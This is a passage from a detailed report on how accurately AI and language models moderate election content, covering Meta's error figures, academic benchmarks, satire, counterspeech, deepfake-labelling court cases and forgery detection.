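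Meta's own employees told the Guardian in November that the models often fail to understand nuance, particularly in languages other than English, and take down posts that should stay up. *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) summarises their accounts and quotes one insider as saying "it's been really a mess". Some of the remaining teams have half the staff they used to. Meta replied with the 13% and 10% figures, and called claims that it enforces its rules according to political affiliation "baseless".

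Both accounts could be true. The employees are anonymous and gave no error rates, and some of their colleagues have lost their jobs. But Meta's figures are averages, and a model that makes fewer mistakes than people on many routine cases can still make more on sarcastic posts in Swahili.

### Meta's precision figures

In January 2025, Meta estimated that one or two in every ten of its removals may have been mistakes. By May, Meta's *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025) reported that the company had halved enforcement mistakes in the United States. Engadget's *Facebook sees rise in violent content and harassment after policy changes* pointed out that Meta did not explain the calculation. The same article notes that spam removals had dropped from 730 million to 366 million a quarter. Those are not US figures, so they can't show whether fewer removals explain the drop in US mistakes,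 but a company that removes half as much will make about half as many wrong removals even if its accuracy doesn't improve. Social Media Today made the same objection to Meta's later reports.

Meta has since begun to publish precision, the share of removals that were correct, which doesn't improve merely because the company removes less. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) put precision at more than 90% on Facebook and more than 87% on Instagram. Even so, Nightingale's *Meta touts reduction in policy enforcement mistakes* cites company figures of over 36.5 million false removals on Facebook and 16.2 million on Instagram that quarter. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) gives the latest precision figures, around 91% for Facebook and 92% for Instagram at the end of June 2026.

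To estimate precision, people re-examine a sample of the posts that Meta acted on. According to Meta's *Precision* (2025), two people may review a post, with a third breaking any tie. This method is sound, but the result combines every kind of enforcement, including older classifiers and human reviewers, so it does not measure the precision of the language models alone. It also excludes violations that Meta missed.

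Meta's precision figure is an average over everything it removes, which is the bigger problem for elections. Meta's *False Positive Volume* (2025) contrasts hundreds of millions of spam removals a quarter with fewer than 10 million for violence and incitement, and warns against applying the overall precision to the smaller category. If a platform removed 300 million spam posts with 91% precision and 1 million election posts with 40% precision, its overall precision would still be 90.8%, even though 600,000 of the election removals were wrong.

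Meta measures precision separately for each type of harm when it counts false removals. If a category has too few samples for a reliable estimate, the company uses the precision of the next broader group. This is reasonable for a whole platform, but for a rare category such as voter interference, it could replace the precision figure that voters care about with an average for more common violations.

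Averages over time can be just as misleading. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) mentions a bug that more than doubled false removals during "a very brief period" late in 2025. A few days of extra errors hardly affect a quarterly average, but they could fall just before a vote.

According to the same document, AI will help measure how much violating content remains on the platforms. If the models that check for missed violations resemble those that moderate, the checks may miss the same posts.

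### Tests on real posts

Academic tests are smaller than Meta's, but their methods are published. The most useful test of current models is in *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026). Majumdar, Paul and colleagues collected 4,000 posts, many with images, from the social network Bluesky. Two of the researchers labelled every post under Bluesky's rules, and a third settled disagreements. The team then gave several models the rules and the posts.

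The researchers judged 2.7% of 1,000 randomly drawn posts to be violations. The table shows how the main models and Bluesky's own moderation system did on that sample. The last column can be calculated from the other two and the base rate.

| System | Precision | Share of violations missed | Share of permitted posts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 | 55% | 33% | About 1.5% |
| Gemma 4 | 42% | 33% | About 2.6% |
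| Qwen 3.5 | 44% | 38% | About 2.2% |
| GPT-5.6 | 31% | 42% | About 3.6% |
| Bluesky's system | 100% | 88% | 0% |

Even the best model was wrong about nearly half the posts it flagged, and it missed a third of the violations. Bluesky's system, which combines software with human moderators, made no false removals in this sample because it acted on almost no posts. The sample contained fewer than 30 violations, so chance may explain some of the differences between models.

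The same models reached a precision of 87% or 88% on posts that Bluesky had already moderated, mainly because about five in six of those posts were violations.

More encouragingly, none of the four models in the table flagged any of 1,000 posts by verified organisations, including news outlets and government bodies, when given the full rules. This is weak evidence about ordinary political speech, because institutions write more cautiously than angry voters. More detailed rules helped, roughly halving the number of posts that models flagged compared with category descriptions alone.

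Specialised safety models did badly. Llama Guard, using its own list of hazards, flagged 15% of the posts from verified organisations. With Bluesky's rules in its prompt, it flagged about 4% of them but still missed half the violations in the random sample. The general-purpose model it is based on missed only 17%.

*The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues, 2026) uses 540,000 tweets in eight languages, representative of a single day on Twitter in September 2022. Trained native speakers labelled each tweet three times, and only 0.29% were hateful. When OpenAI's GPT-5.1 caught a high share of the hateful tweets, its precision was very low. None of the older classifiers achieved both high precision and high recall at any threshold. Many of their false positives were crude or aggressive posts that attacked no protected group, and a good deal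 of campaign talk fits that description.

The older classifiers were much better at ranking tweets. About half of all hateful tweets were among the 3.2% of tweets that a classifier scored highest, so a platform could use the scores to decide which tweets human moderators read first. Tonneau and colleagues conclude that moderation without human review leaves up more hate and removes more legitimate speech. Their evidence supports this for hate speech, although they tested only one large language model and gave it no worked examples.

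The best source on posts about an actual election is *Wisdom of the LLM Crowd* by Wang, Khatiwada and colleagues (2026). They gathered nearly 100,000 posts from X that contained both "election" and "2024", and had six models sort them into five categories. For 1,000 of the posts, the reference label was the majority view of three crowd workers. Groups of three models, voting together, found on average 85% of the posts that the workers had labelled speculation and 81% of those labelled conspiracy, but only 64% of the hate speech and an even smaller share of the satire.

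These recall figures are limited evidence of how well language models moderate. The models date from 2024 and early 2025, and the researchers emphasise recall because they want to detect harmful content. A moderator also has to avoid wrongly removing posts, and speculation about an election is normally allowed. About 60% of the posts received at least one of the five labels, so a platform that removed every labelled post would delete most of the conversation.

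No published test appears to give both error rates of a current language model for false voting instructions, voter intimidation or fake candidate accounts. The Bluesky labels in the test by Majumdar and colleagues cover sexual and graphic content, self-harm, rudeness, intolerance and threats, and no expert moderators checked the political posts. Scores for detecting deepfakes measure a different skill. Any figure for how accurately language models enforce election rules is therefore extrapolated from something else.

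### Same post, different model

Some tests measure how often systems disagree with one another, which requires no reference labels. In *Model-Dependent Moderation*, Fasching and Lelkes (2025) gave identical sentences to seven systems. Four were general language models (Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o, Mistral Large and DeepSeek V3), two were moderation services from OpenAI and Mistral, and one was Google's Perspective API, an older tool that scores text for toxicity.

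The researchers built 1.3 million sentences from a template. Each combined "all" or "some" with one of 125 groups and a phrase, usually a hateful one. Some also called for exclusion or violence, and a minority were neutral or positive, to test for false alarms. Because the sentences vary one element at a time, they can show whether a system treats the same insult differently when only the target changes.

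The Annenberg School for Communication's *AI Platforms Are Inconsistent in Detecting Hate Speech* reports that the systems agreed most about insults based on race, gender and sexual orientation, and least about those based on education, interests or class. Mistral's moderation service was the most likely to call a sentence hateful, while GPT-4o and Perspective were the most restrained. PsyPost's *AI hate speech detectors show major inconsistencies, new study reveals* gives two politically relevant examples. A hateful sentence about "woke people" received a huge range of scores, and one about Christians scored very high with one model and much lower with another.

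When two systems give opposite verdicts on the same sentence under the same rule, at least one is wrong, though the disagreement doesn't show which. People rarely write in templates, so templated sentences are an imperfect test of how the systems handle real posts. Voters argue about class, education and "woke" politics all the time, so moderation of these topics should not depend on which supplier a platform chooses.

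Models with similar test scores can still disagree about which posts to flag. In *Beyond Binary Detection* (2026), GPT-4o and Gemini 3.0 Flash performed comparably on cancer posts that people had labelled. Researchers then ran both models on about 134,000 Reddit posts. GPT-4o flagged 2,933 as misinformation and Gemini flagged 3,680. Both flagged 1,730 of the same posts, about a third of all the posts that at least one model flagged.

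Medical claims, including those about cancer, should be easier to check than most campaign claims, so agreement about elections would probably be lower, if anything.

### Languages other than English

Meta says its new systems work in languages spoken by 98% of people online, but that figure doesn't measure how accurate they are in each language. Tonneau and colleagues found particularly poor performance in non-European languages. Performance was also worse in English than in several other European languages, although developers have far more English data. They also simulated a system in which software ranks posts and people review those at the top. About 1,000 moderators could prevent much of the exposure to hateful posts in German, but at least ten times as many were needed for a comparable result in Arabic.

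Accuracy can vary widely even between languages in the same test. *ALTO* (2026), a collection of online gender-based abuse, includes Arabic, French and Swahili. Depending on the type of abuse, models missed 12% to 47% of it in French and 33% to 80% in Swahili. One of the worst performers in Swahili relied on translation, which seems to have lost the signals that made a post abusive.

Training on local examples closed much of the gap, raising the best recall in Swahili from 47% to 82%. The weakness is therefore at least partly due to a lack of data, which a platform can fix by paying native speakers to label posts. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) draws a similar lesson from AfriHate, a hate-speech dataset that native speakers labelled in fifteen African languages. Performance depended heavily on the language. The AfriHate paper also describes places where platforms had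 neglected moderation altogether and others where keyword filters had removed innocent posts.

Even a separate score for each language may not show which errors a system makes. *What Majority Labels Hide* (2026) compares systems for detecting sexism in several Arabic dialects. Some had similar overall scores but made opposite errors. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra could flag religious discussion of modesty and neutral debate about gender roles, while smaller trained models could miss politely worded sexism. In an election where family law is an issue, flagging such discussion would suppress one of the main arguments, while missing polite sexism would leave abuse of female candidates online.

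English prompts gave better results than prompts written in the language of the posts in 34 of 40 comparisons, even with models built for Arabic. Combining the dialects into one score also hid differences between them, so a platform could report good results in Arabic while serving speakers of one dialect badly.

There is less evidence on political speech in these languages. *Not All Pretraining are Created Equal* (2026) tests small trained classifiers, rather than prompted language models, on polarising posts in English and Swahili. In one task, most of the false positives inspected were heated but legitimate political complaints, such as "This administration has completely failed on every promise". The classifiers also made errors on posts that mixed Swahili with English, which is how Kenyans often write. A large language model may well be more accurate on such posts, but that needs testing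 before a Kenyan election.

### When the labellers disagree

Every error rate so far depends on reference labels, which are unreliable for political posts. In Wang and colleagues' study of American election posts, crowd workers agreed on 91% of their judgements about hate speech. But most posts plainly contained none, so workers who disagreed about every difficult case would still have agreed most of the time. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance, they scored only 0.18 for hate speech and 0.15 for speculation.

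Among the workers who labeled the posts, those further to the right were more likely to call a post hate speech and slightly less likely to call it speculation. The effects were small, but only three of the 34 workers were Republicans, while 14 were Democrats. A different group would have produced somewhat different reference labels, and some of the models' "errors" would have counted as correct.

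Careful labellers also have trouble with hard cases. Majumdar and colleagues agreed closely over their whole collection, but when two of them reviewed posts on which Gemma and Qwen had disagreed, their agreement was only fair. When one model had called a post rude and the other safe, the two researchers preferred the same verdict just 40% of the time. *The Gray Area* (2026) likewise reports that models have more difficulty with posts that divide Reddit's moderators.

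Disagreement over labels limits how accurate even a perfect model can appear. Suppose 100 of 10,000 posts break a rule. Labellers recognise 90 of them but also mark 99 (1%) of the 9,900 permitted posts as violations, so the reference labels contain 189 violations. A model that flags exactly the 100 real violations matches only 90 of the 189, so its measured recall is 48%, although its true recall is 100%.

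Measured accuracy may also be too high. Meta's models learned partly from its reviewers' past decisions, so they may reproduce the reviewers' habits. If reviewers with the same habits set the reference labels, the errors they share with the model are counted as correct.

Small changes in how people label content can also shift a platform's published figures, even for nudity, which is much easier to recognise than a misleading claim about a candidate. Meta's estimate of how much adult nudity remained on Instagram rose from 0.06–0.07% to 0.09–0.11% at the end of 2025. The company attributed the apparent rise to changes in reviewer training and review procedures.

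*What Majority Labels Hide* sensibly recommends reporting errors separately for posts on which labellers agreed and posts on which they split. If trained labellers all agree that a notice gives the wrong polling date, a model that leaves it up has made an error. If they split almost evenly over whether an insult to the governor's supporters is hateful, whether the model is marked right or wrong depends mostly on which side had the majority.

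## Why are satire and criticism removed by mistake?

Some political posts are hard to moderate because their meaning differs from their literal wording. A parodist attributes invented remarks to a real candidate, and a critic repeats a lie to refute it. A model that reads these posts literally will find that they closely match rules against fabricated quotations or false claims, but removing them would usually be a mistake.

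### Jokes that match the rule

In August 2024 a Facebook user posted a poster for the 1994 comedy *Dumb and Dumber* with the actors' faces replaced by those of Kamala Harris, then the Democratic presidential candidate, and her running mate, Tim Walz. As in the original, the two figures were grabbing each other's nipples through their clothes. The caption included a shrug and two raised middle fingers. Meta removed the post under its bullying and harassment policy, which bans "derogatory sexualized photoshop or drawings", according to the Oversight Board's *Summary Decision on Satirical Harris-Walz Image Highlights Risk of Political Speech*.

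The post fits a literal reading of the rule fairly well, because someone had altered a picture, the gesture was faintly sexual and the comparison was unflattering. But the gesture was already in the film poster, and the joke was about the candidates' intelligence. After the user appealed and the Board took up the case, Meta decided that the rule did not cover the image. In Meta's *Depiction of Candidates for U.S. Elections* (2024), the company admits that it removed the post in error. The Washington Times (2024) quotes the Board as calling the post "nothing more than a commonplace satirical image of prominent politicians". The Board published its decision on 23 October, 13 days before the election.

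Meta attributes the removal to an "initial review" and does not say whether a person or software carried it out. The case therefore can't count as a language model's error, but a model could easily make the same mistake by checking each feature of an image separately against the wording of a rule.

Policy writers often add an exception for satire, which helps only if the model can recognise it. The older models that Wang and colleagues tested on American election posts detected a smaller share of the satire than of the hate speech. Missing the satire doesn't always lead to a removal, though, since the model may still classify the post as breaking no rule.

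To know whether its satire exception works, a platform also needs to measure the share of satire that the model removes and the share of forgeries that it allows as satire. It needs both figures because a model could reduce the first to zero by labeling every post as satire, or the second to zero by labeling none.

### Quoting what you condemn

Philosophers distinguish between using words and mentioning them. Someone who writes "You can vote by text message" is using the sentence to make a claim, while someone who writes "The notice about voting by text message is fake" is only mentioning the claim. Counterspeech, which answers hateful or false posts, often has to repeat their wording.

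Gligorić, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech*, tested whether language models could distinguish using harmful language from mentioning it. They paired hateful statements with replies by experts, and false statements, many of them about COVID vaccines, with replies by social media users and recruited participants. In one task, three OpenAI models (GPT-4, GPT-3.5 Turbo and an instruction-following version of GPT-3.5) had to make this distinction for each text. In another, they had to decide, as a moderator would, whether each text was hate speech or misinformation.

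GPT-4 misclassified mention as use in 20% of the replies to hate speech and 23% of the replies to misinformation. GPT-3.5 Turbo made this error in only 8% of the replies to misinformation, but it misclassified half of the actual misinformation as mention.

All three models made fewer errors overall when moderating misinformation than they had when distinguishing use from mention, but slightly more when moderating hate speech.

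| Model | Replies to hate speech classed as hateful | Hate speech missed | Replies to misinformation classed as misinformation | Misinformation missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 9% | 20% | 10% | 8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 11% | 22% | 22% | 14% |
| GPT-3.5, instruction-following | 26% | 13% | 26% | 19% |

Models seem to make many of these mistakes because they confuse quoting a statement with asserting it. GPT-4 misclassified 16% of replies where it had confused the two, but under 5% of replies where it had not.

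GPT-4 misclassified 25% of replies to misinformation as misinformation when the replies contained quotation marks, compared with 10% when they didn't. Yet people ordinarily use quotation marks to distance themselves from someone else's words. Gligorić and colleagues suggest that verbatim quotations tend to contain more severe language. Strong words of disagreement, such as "fake" and "lying", made a mistake less likely. This is a problem for election officials, whose corrections tend to be calm and to quote the false claim exactly.

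The researchers then tried a longer prompt. It stated that mentioning harmful language does not make a text harmful, gave examples, and instructed GPT-4 to reason step by step, first deciding whether the text used or mentioned the language and then whether to flag it. The share of replies wrongly classed as hateful fell from 8.9% to 1.6%, and the share wrongly classed as misinformation fell from 10.2% to 4.2%. Recall, the share of actual hate speech or misinformation that the model caught, also fell slightly, from 80.0% to 77.6% for hate speech and from 92.0% to 89.6% for misinformation.

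Whether that trade-off is worthwhile depends on how many people repeat a rumour and how many refute it. Suppose 1,000 posts claim that people can vote by text message and 1,000 posts correct them. At GPT-4's rates for misinformation, the longer prompt would save about 60 corrections from wrongful removal and leave up about 24 more copies of the rumour. Most people would probably accept that. With 10,000 copies of the rumour, the prompt would save the same 60 corrections but leave up about 240 more copies. If a false removal is four times as bad as a miss, the gain and the loss would then almost exactly cancel out.

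GPT-4 is several generations old, and current models probably make fewer of these mistakes. In the Bluesky test, the four newer models flagged no posts by verified organisations, which included news outlets that report what other people say. But *What Majority Labels Hide* found that GPT-5.6 Terra could still flag neutral debate about gender roles as sexist, which also mistakes discussing an idea for holding it.

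### Slogans that sound like threats

Protesters in Iran have long chanted "marg bar", followed by the name of whatever or whoever they oppose. The phrase literally means "death to", but is often used to mean "down with". Meta removed a Facebook post that used it against Ali Khamenei, then Iran's supreme leader. It applied its rule on violence and incitement, which prohibits threats that could lead to death or serious violence. The user appealed, and the Oversight Board overturned the removal in *Iran protest slogan* (2024).

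JURIST's *Meta restores post about Iran supreme leader* (2023) reports that the Board found no violation, so it did not need to make a newsworthiness exception. This matters for automated moderation because an exception depends on someone noticing that a particular post deserves it, whereas a finding that the phrase is not a threat can be added to the policy prompt to protect every similar post.

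The error here came largely from Meta's written rules. The Oversight Board told the company to publish its criteria for permitting rhetorical threats against heads of state, and to instruct its reviewers that the slogan did not break the rule in the context of the Iranian protests. A reviewer or model that followed the old wording could have removed the post without misreading anything.

Meta accepted that the slogan was an integral part of political speech in the protests and, on its own, unlikely to put anyone in physical danger. But Meta's *Oversight Board Selects a Case Involving a Cartoon Depicting Iran’s Supreme Leader* also cites the company's "limited ability to know someone's intent", which is a fair objection. "Death to" followed by a head of state's name, in the middle of mass protests, is almost certainly rhetoric, but the same words followed by a county election clerk's name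 and home address may well not be. The model therefore has to judge from the target, the accompanying details and events in the country.

A list of approved slogans would help with well-known phrases but would always lag behind protesters, who invent new ones. Language models should have an advantage over keyword filters, since their training data usually includes an idiom such as "marg bar" in many settings. But they can only use that knowledge if the prompt allows it, and an instruction to remove "any call for a person's death" gives them little scope to treat such a phrase as an idiom.

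### Facts outside the post

Even a model that is good at recognising satire may not receive the context it needs. A reply that reads "Great, see you all at the polls on Wednesday" looks like false voting information unless the model is also given the post above it, which mocks a candidate who got the date wrong. A joke about a gaffe from two days ago looks like a fabricated claim to a model whose training ended months earlier, unless the platform supplies recent news. An absurd announcement may be recognisable as satire only if the model has the information that a known comedian posted it.

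A post's source and caption can change whether a platform should remove it. Suppose a platform permits satire but bans invented quotations that a post presents as real. A satire page publishes a picture of Ana Reyes, a fictional candidate for governor, beside the words "I will keep the hospital open for everyone who voted for me," which she never said. Somebody crops out the page's name and posts the picture without comment. Somebody else believes the quotation and reposts it with the caption "She actually said this. Share before Tuesday."

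| Version | The fact that matters most | Chance that it breaks the rule | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original on the satire page | The page is well known for satire | 2% | Leave it up |
| Cropped screenshot with no caption | The picture first appeared on a satire page | 60% | Label it and name the source |
| Believer's repost | The caption presents the quotation as real | 95% | Remove it |

The percentages are made up, and the decisions follow the earlier thresholds for a platform that can label posts, about 0.56 for a label and 0.85 for removal. Now suppose the model receives only the picture's text, so it has to give every version the same score. If 20 of every 100 copies come from the satire page, 50 are bare screenshots and 30 are believers' reposts, a well-calibrated model will score all of them at about 59%. The platform will then label every copy, marking the original joke as a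 suspected forgery and leaving up the version most likely to deceive people.

The believer in this example is not lying, but the repost still misleads readers. Sincerity is a good reason not to penalize the believer's account, but it does not justify leaving the false claim uncorrected.

Other facts would also change the decisions. If Reyes had really made the remark, all three versions would be permitted speech, and labelling the quotation fake would be a serious error. Satire sometimes comes true. The U.S. District Court for the District of Hawaii's *Order (1) Granting Plaintiffs’ Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026) notes that some satirical headlines from The Babylon Bee, an American humour site, later became actual headlines. And if the invented quotation told Reyes's supporters to vote on Wednesday, the day after the election, even the satire page's version could lead people to miss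 the vote once it spread beyond the page's usual readers.

Giving the model the account's history, the thread and recent news costs more per post. It also makes the verdict depend on who is speaking, so a platform would have to check that the model uses an account's history to recognise satire and not to favour a party.

### "It was only a joke"

An exception for satire also helps people who want to deceive. Someone who forges a notice about polling places can put "parody" in a profile that few readers will open, and point to it if the platform objects. Counterspeech is open to the same abuse. A post that reads "I can't believe people are saying you can vote by text message" mentions the rumour without asserting it, but may spread it just as well as a post that does. Gligorić and colleagues acknowledge that people can hide their intentions by presenting a statement as someone else's, and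 that protecting counterspeech may let some harmful content through.

A model can't rely on the speaker's intent alone to identify deception, because it can't observe intent and a forger will lie about it. Checking whether anyone was fooled doesn't work either, because readers have mistaken The Babylon Bee's articles for real news, and fact-checkers have examined them, even though the site openly describes itself as satirical.

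A better approach is to look for signs that are hard to fake. A years-long record of recognisable satire is hard to create in the last week of a campaign, while the word "parody" takes a second to type. A signal in the post itself is also more useful than one only in the profile, because it may survive a screenshot. Someone who adds a disclaimer after a complaint deserves less benefit of the doubt than someone who had it from the start.

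A platform can reasonably give the satire defence very little weight when a post gives false instructions on how to vote. Removing a joke about the polling date does little harm, since the comedian can make the same point without a believable false date, while a voter who acts on the joke may lose the chance to vote. Meta's list of banned false claims about voting has no exception for humour, which fits this reasoning. The defence deserves more weight for invented remarks by politicians, because much political satire mocks the powerful by exaggerating what they say, and a candidate can usually deny a quotation.

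### Should satire have to carry a label?

Courts have been mostly hostile to California's 2024 attempt to make labels on satire compulsory. Such labels seem like an easy compromise because they let the joke stay up without fooling anyone.

The dispute began in July 2024, when Christopher Kohls, who posts as "Mr Reagan", released a video in which an AI imitation of Kamala Harris's voice described her as "the ultimate diversity hire". Kohls had labelled the video a parody, according to the Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute's *Kohls v. Bonta*, an account by his lawyers. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, denounced the video. In September he signed two laws about such material, and Kohls sued within minutes.

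One of the laws, AB 2839, applied to people who distributed altered election media. It covered media that would falsely seem authentic to a reasonable person and were likely either to harm a candidate's reputation or electoral prospects or to undermine confidence in an election's outcome. Satire was lawful if it carried a disclaimer. Newsom's office said that satire "remains alive and well in California" (Fortune, 2024).

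In *Kohls v. Bonta* (2025), the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California ruled the state's law on election deepfakes unconstitutional. Judge John Mendez accepted that the state had a compelling interest in protecting elections from deepfakes, and cited the fake Biden calls in New Hampshire. But a law that restricts political speech because of its content must use the least restrictive means available, and Mendez thought California had not shown that fact-checking, counterspeech and existing defamation laws would fail.

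California argued that satire was safe because it does not pretend to be an authentic record. But the state had earlier conceded that a voter might have taken Kohls's video for real, so satirists would have felt compelled to add the label. Mendez wrote that a mandatory disclaimer "would kill the joke", and this one had to be so large that it would often have filled the screen.

That phrase is more persuasive about a disclaimer that covers the whole picture than about a small line of text in the corner. Many jokes still work on a page that everyone knows is satirical. But Mendez's legal objection goes further, because the ruling treats even a purely factual label as compelled speech when the government imposes it on non-commercial speakers. It also suggests a narrower law, aimed at demonstrably false statements about the time, date, place or manner of voting.

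In January 2026, the U.S. District Court for the District of Hawaii also struck down Hawaii's law, three days before its restrictions were due to resume for the election year. The law allowed altered election media only with a disclaimer, which in a video had to stay on screen throughout, in letters at least as large as any other text. Dawn O'Brien, one of the challengers, wanted to post an AI-made picture of Governor Josh Green holding a sign that read "Satire and parody require labels". The state's own expert had agreed that media literacy makes people less likely to believe deepfakes, and objected mainly that it costs more than a ban.

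Challengers have had less success in Minnesota, which made it a crime to share election deepfakes. In December 2025 a federal judge found that X had not shown enough risk of harm to bring its challenge (Weld, 2025, *Judge Rejects X's Early Attempt To Block Minn. Deepfake Law*). Kohls and a state legislator had asked for the law to be suspended, and in February 2026 a federal appeals court upheld the denial of their request (MLex, 2026, *Minn. legislator, content creator fail to win deepfake law injunction appeal*). Neither decision settles whether the law is constitutional.

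California's other law, AB 2655, is more directly relevant to moderation because it would have required large platforms to remove or label deceptive election media that users reported. Mendez struck it down too, ruling that Section 230, a federal law, stops states from treating platforms as the publishers of their users' posts. California appealed that ruling, but not the one on AB 2839.

Alliance Defending Freedom's *Answering Brief of Appellees Rumble Inc., Rumble Canada Inc., The Babylon Bee* (2026), written for opponents of a California law, argues that the law would give platforms 36 hours to decide whether a reported post was satire but does not define the term. The brief adds that the law penalises platforms for leaving up a forgery but not for removing a joke. California replies that platforms would have to act only on posts that users report.

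The point about one-sided penalties follows from the threshold formula, even though opponents of a law are likely to exaggerate its burdens. If the law adds a legal cost of 15 to every miss, a platform has to lower its threshold from 0.8 to 4 / (4 + 16), or 0.2. It would then remove a post it considered 70% likely to be satire. Limiting the duty to reported posts would reduce the number of decisions but not change that incentive, and a campaign's supporters could report every joke about their candidate.

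The constitutional limits in these cases apply to governments, so platforms can adopt their own labelling rules. AB 2655 prescribed a notice stating that the media "has been manipulated and is not authentic", which would be true of the Reyes picture but would not distinguish satire from forgery. A platform could instead label the cropped copies with a line such as "This picture comes from a satire page" and leave the original unlabelled. To do this, it would have to recognise cropped, compressed or re-recorded copies.

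## Why do forgeries stay up?

Many forgeries, meaning fabricated or altered media presented as real, stay up even though no one claims they were jokes. The platform may never select the post for review, or the model that reviews it may be unable to determine whether a recording or quotation is authentic. Sometimes the rules allow the forgery, and sometimes the platform removes it only after most voters have seen it.

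A more accurate model helps only with recognising forgeries. If 60% of forgeries never reach the model and it recognises 90% of the rest, the platform catches only 36% of all forgeries. A forgery that the rules permit does not count as a missed violation, however many people it deceives.

### Reports that nobody reviewed

In November 2025, a Facebook user posted an album attacking a Labour councillor in Scotland. In one short, apparently AI-generated video, she seemed to say that refugees were welcome "even if they rape our women, because white people do that too". According to the Oversight Board's *Board to Examine AI Impersonation of British Politician* (2026), the album also included a second video, with seemingly AI-generated audio of a protester praising Antifa, and an apparently real photograph that named the councillor and other women at a protest against the far right. The caption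 accused her of tax evasion without evidence. The photograph probably made the fake remark more believable, because she really had taken the side that the video mocked.

The councillor and another user reported the video as bullying and harassment. According to the Oversight Board's *AI Video Faking UK Politician's Immigration Views* (2026), Meta's systems did not prioritise it for human review. Both users appealed, and again nobody at Meta reviewed the video. The other user then took the case to the Board.

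Something similar had happened a year earlier, in the last two weeks before a parliamentary election in Iraqi Kurdistan. A media outlet affiliated with the Kurdistan Democratic Party (KDP) posted a two-minute recording on Facebook. It supposedly captured the brothers Bafel and Qubad Talabani, of the rival Patriotic Union of Kurdistan (PUK), planning to rig the vote. The outlet's page had about 4 million followers, and the post drew about 200,000 views.

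Meta automatically closed the first user's report of the recording, according to the Oversight Board's *Alleged Audio Call to Rig Elections in Iraqi Kurdistan* (2025). A separate system for spotting posts that may go viral also flagged the recording, but Meta closed that case because the "virality was not high enough". Meta also closed a second user's report, then used a classifier score to reject that user's appeal.

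A virality threshold applied to each post separately works badly for forgeries, which often circulate in many copies. A hundred copies with 20,000 views each total 2 million, but none looks urgent on its own. In Kurdistan, Meta's election team later found three other posts containing the same audio, with more than 1.5 million views between them.

Neither case is evidence about the accuracy of language models. The Board does not say what kind of software ranked the reports, and the Kurdish election took place well before Meta announced its current switch to language models. Those models might even help by making it affordable to review every reported post. Bell (2026) reports in *Oversight Board says Meta's rules for AI deepfakes are consistently and fundamentally* that the Board now wants Meta to prioritise AI content when users report it.

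But a better queue would not have helped the councillor. When the Board selected her case, Meta's specialists finally examined the video and decided to leave it up without a label.

### Plausible and authentic

Suppose a post quotes Ana Reyes, the fictional candidate for governor, as telling donors in private, "We'll have to close the smaller clinics." The post is identical whether she said it or someone invented it, so a model that sees nothing else has to give it the same score in either case. However well the model reads the post, it can at best estimate how often posts like this one turn out to be fake.

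A model can judge from the words alone whether a remark is plausible, for example whether it fits the candidate's record and way of speaking. Plausibility is a poor guide to authenticity, because a competent forger will invent something the candidate might well have said. In the experiments by Barari and colleagues, people were much worse at spotting mundane fakes than outlandish ones. Politicians also say surprising things, so a model that removed every quotation that seemed out of character would delete some genuine gaffes, which voters have good reason to hear about.

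Deciding whether Reyes made the remark requires evidence from outside the post, such as a full recording of the meeting, the accounts of people who were there or the earliest copy of the clip. A language model with a search tool can look for it, but there may be none in the first hours, and there may never be any if the meeting was private.

Suppose 10% of disputed recordings are forgeries, so the odds of forgery are 1 to 9. Each new piece of evidence multiplies the odds by the ratio of how often it appears with forgeries to how often it appears with genuine recordings. The figures below are invented, and each row adds to the evidence in the rows above it.

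| Evidence added | Appears with forgeries | Appears with genuine recordings | Multiplies odds by | Chance of forgery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | n/a | n/a | n/a | 10% |
| The candidate denies it | 95% | 50% | 1.9 | 17% |
| A detector rates it synthetic | 80% | 10% | 8 | 63% |
| A full recording of the meeting lacks the remark | 40% | 1% | 40 | 99% |

The candidate's denial adds little evidence of forgery because politicians also deny genuine recordings. The detector's rating alone would raise the chance of forgery to only 47%, below the earlier threshold of 56% for a label. Together, the rating and the denial are enough for a label but not for removal, which has a threshold of 85%. Removal has to wait for the full recording, and even then it depends on whether the platform's rules call for removing such a forgery.

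The calculation also assumes the pieces of evidence are independent. Two detectors trained on the same fakes may make the same mistakes, so a second rating may add much less than the first.

In the Kurdistan case, Meta relied on outside evidence. It consulted a news outlet based elsewhere and a Trusted Partner, an organisation that advises it on local conditions. They noticed that the conversation in the clip was stilted and lacked natural pauses and that the background sound was disjointed, and they also considered ratings from AI detectors. The Iraqi group Tech4Peace also concluded that the clip was fabricated, apparently before polling day. In its account in the Oversight Board's *Portal de comentarios públicos* (2025), the group refers to the election as taking place "tomorrow".

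The Oversight Board could not see why a technology company as large as Meta needed outsiders to assess suspected forgeries. It made a related criticism in March 2026, in a case about an AI-generated war video, writing that Meta "should be capable of conducting such assessments of harm itself", as quoted in Engadget's *The Oversight Board says Meta needs new rules for AI-generated content*. Local organisations will probably still know things that a central team doesn't, but depending on them is risky when a vote is only a few days away.

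The Board also separated the authenticity of the recording from the truth of the allegation. Evidence that somebody fabricated the conversation would not prove that the PUK had no plan to rig the vote, so a moderator can label the audio as probably fake without deciding whether the allegation is true.

### Detectors and signed files

A synthetic-media detector is a classifier trained on genuine and AI-made files. It looks for traces of generation, such as odd patterns in a voice or lips that don't match the sound, and produces a score. The platform can use that score to move a post up the review queue, or give it to the language model along with the post and the rule. In that case, the model's input should also include how reliable the detector is on this kind of file, because a score of 0.9 may mean much less for a phone video compressed and reposted several times than for a clean studio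 recording.

Detectors did poorly on real-world forgeries in *Deepfake-Eval-2024*, a test that Chandra and colleagues published in 2025. It contains 45 hours of video, 56.5 hours of audio and 1,975 images that circulated in 2024, from 88 websites and in 52 languages. Leading open-source detectors had done well on older academic collections, but on this test a standard measure of how well they rank fakes above genuine files fell by 50% for video, 48% for audio and 45% for images. Commercial detectors did better, but not as well as human forensic analysts. Both generators and detectors have changed since then, but the results are still a good reason to distrust accuracy figures that come only from laboratory collections.

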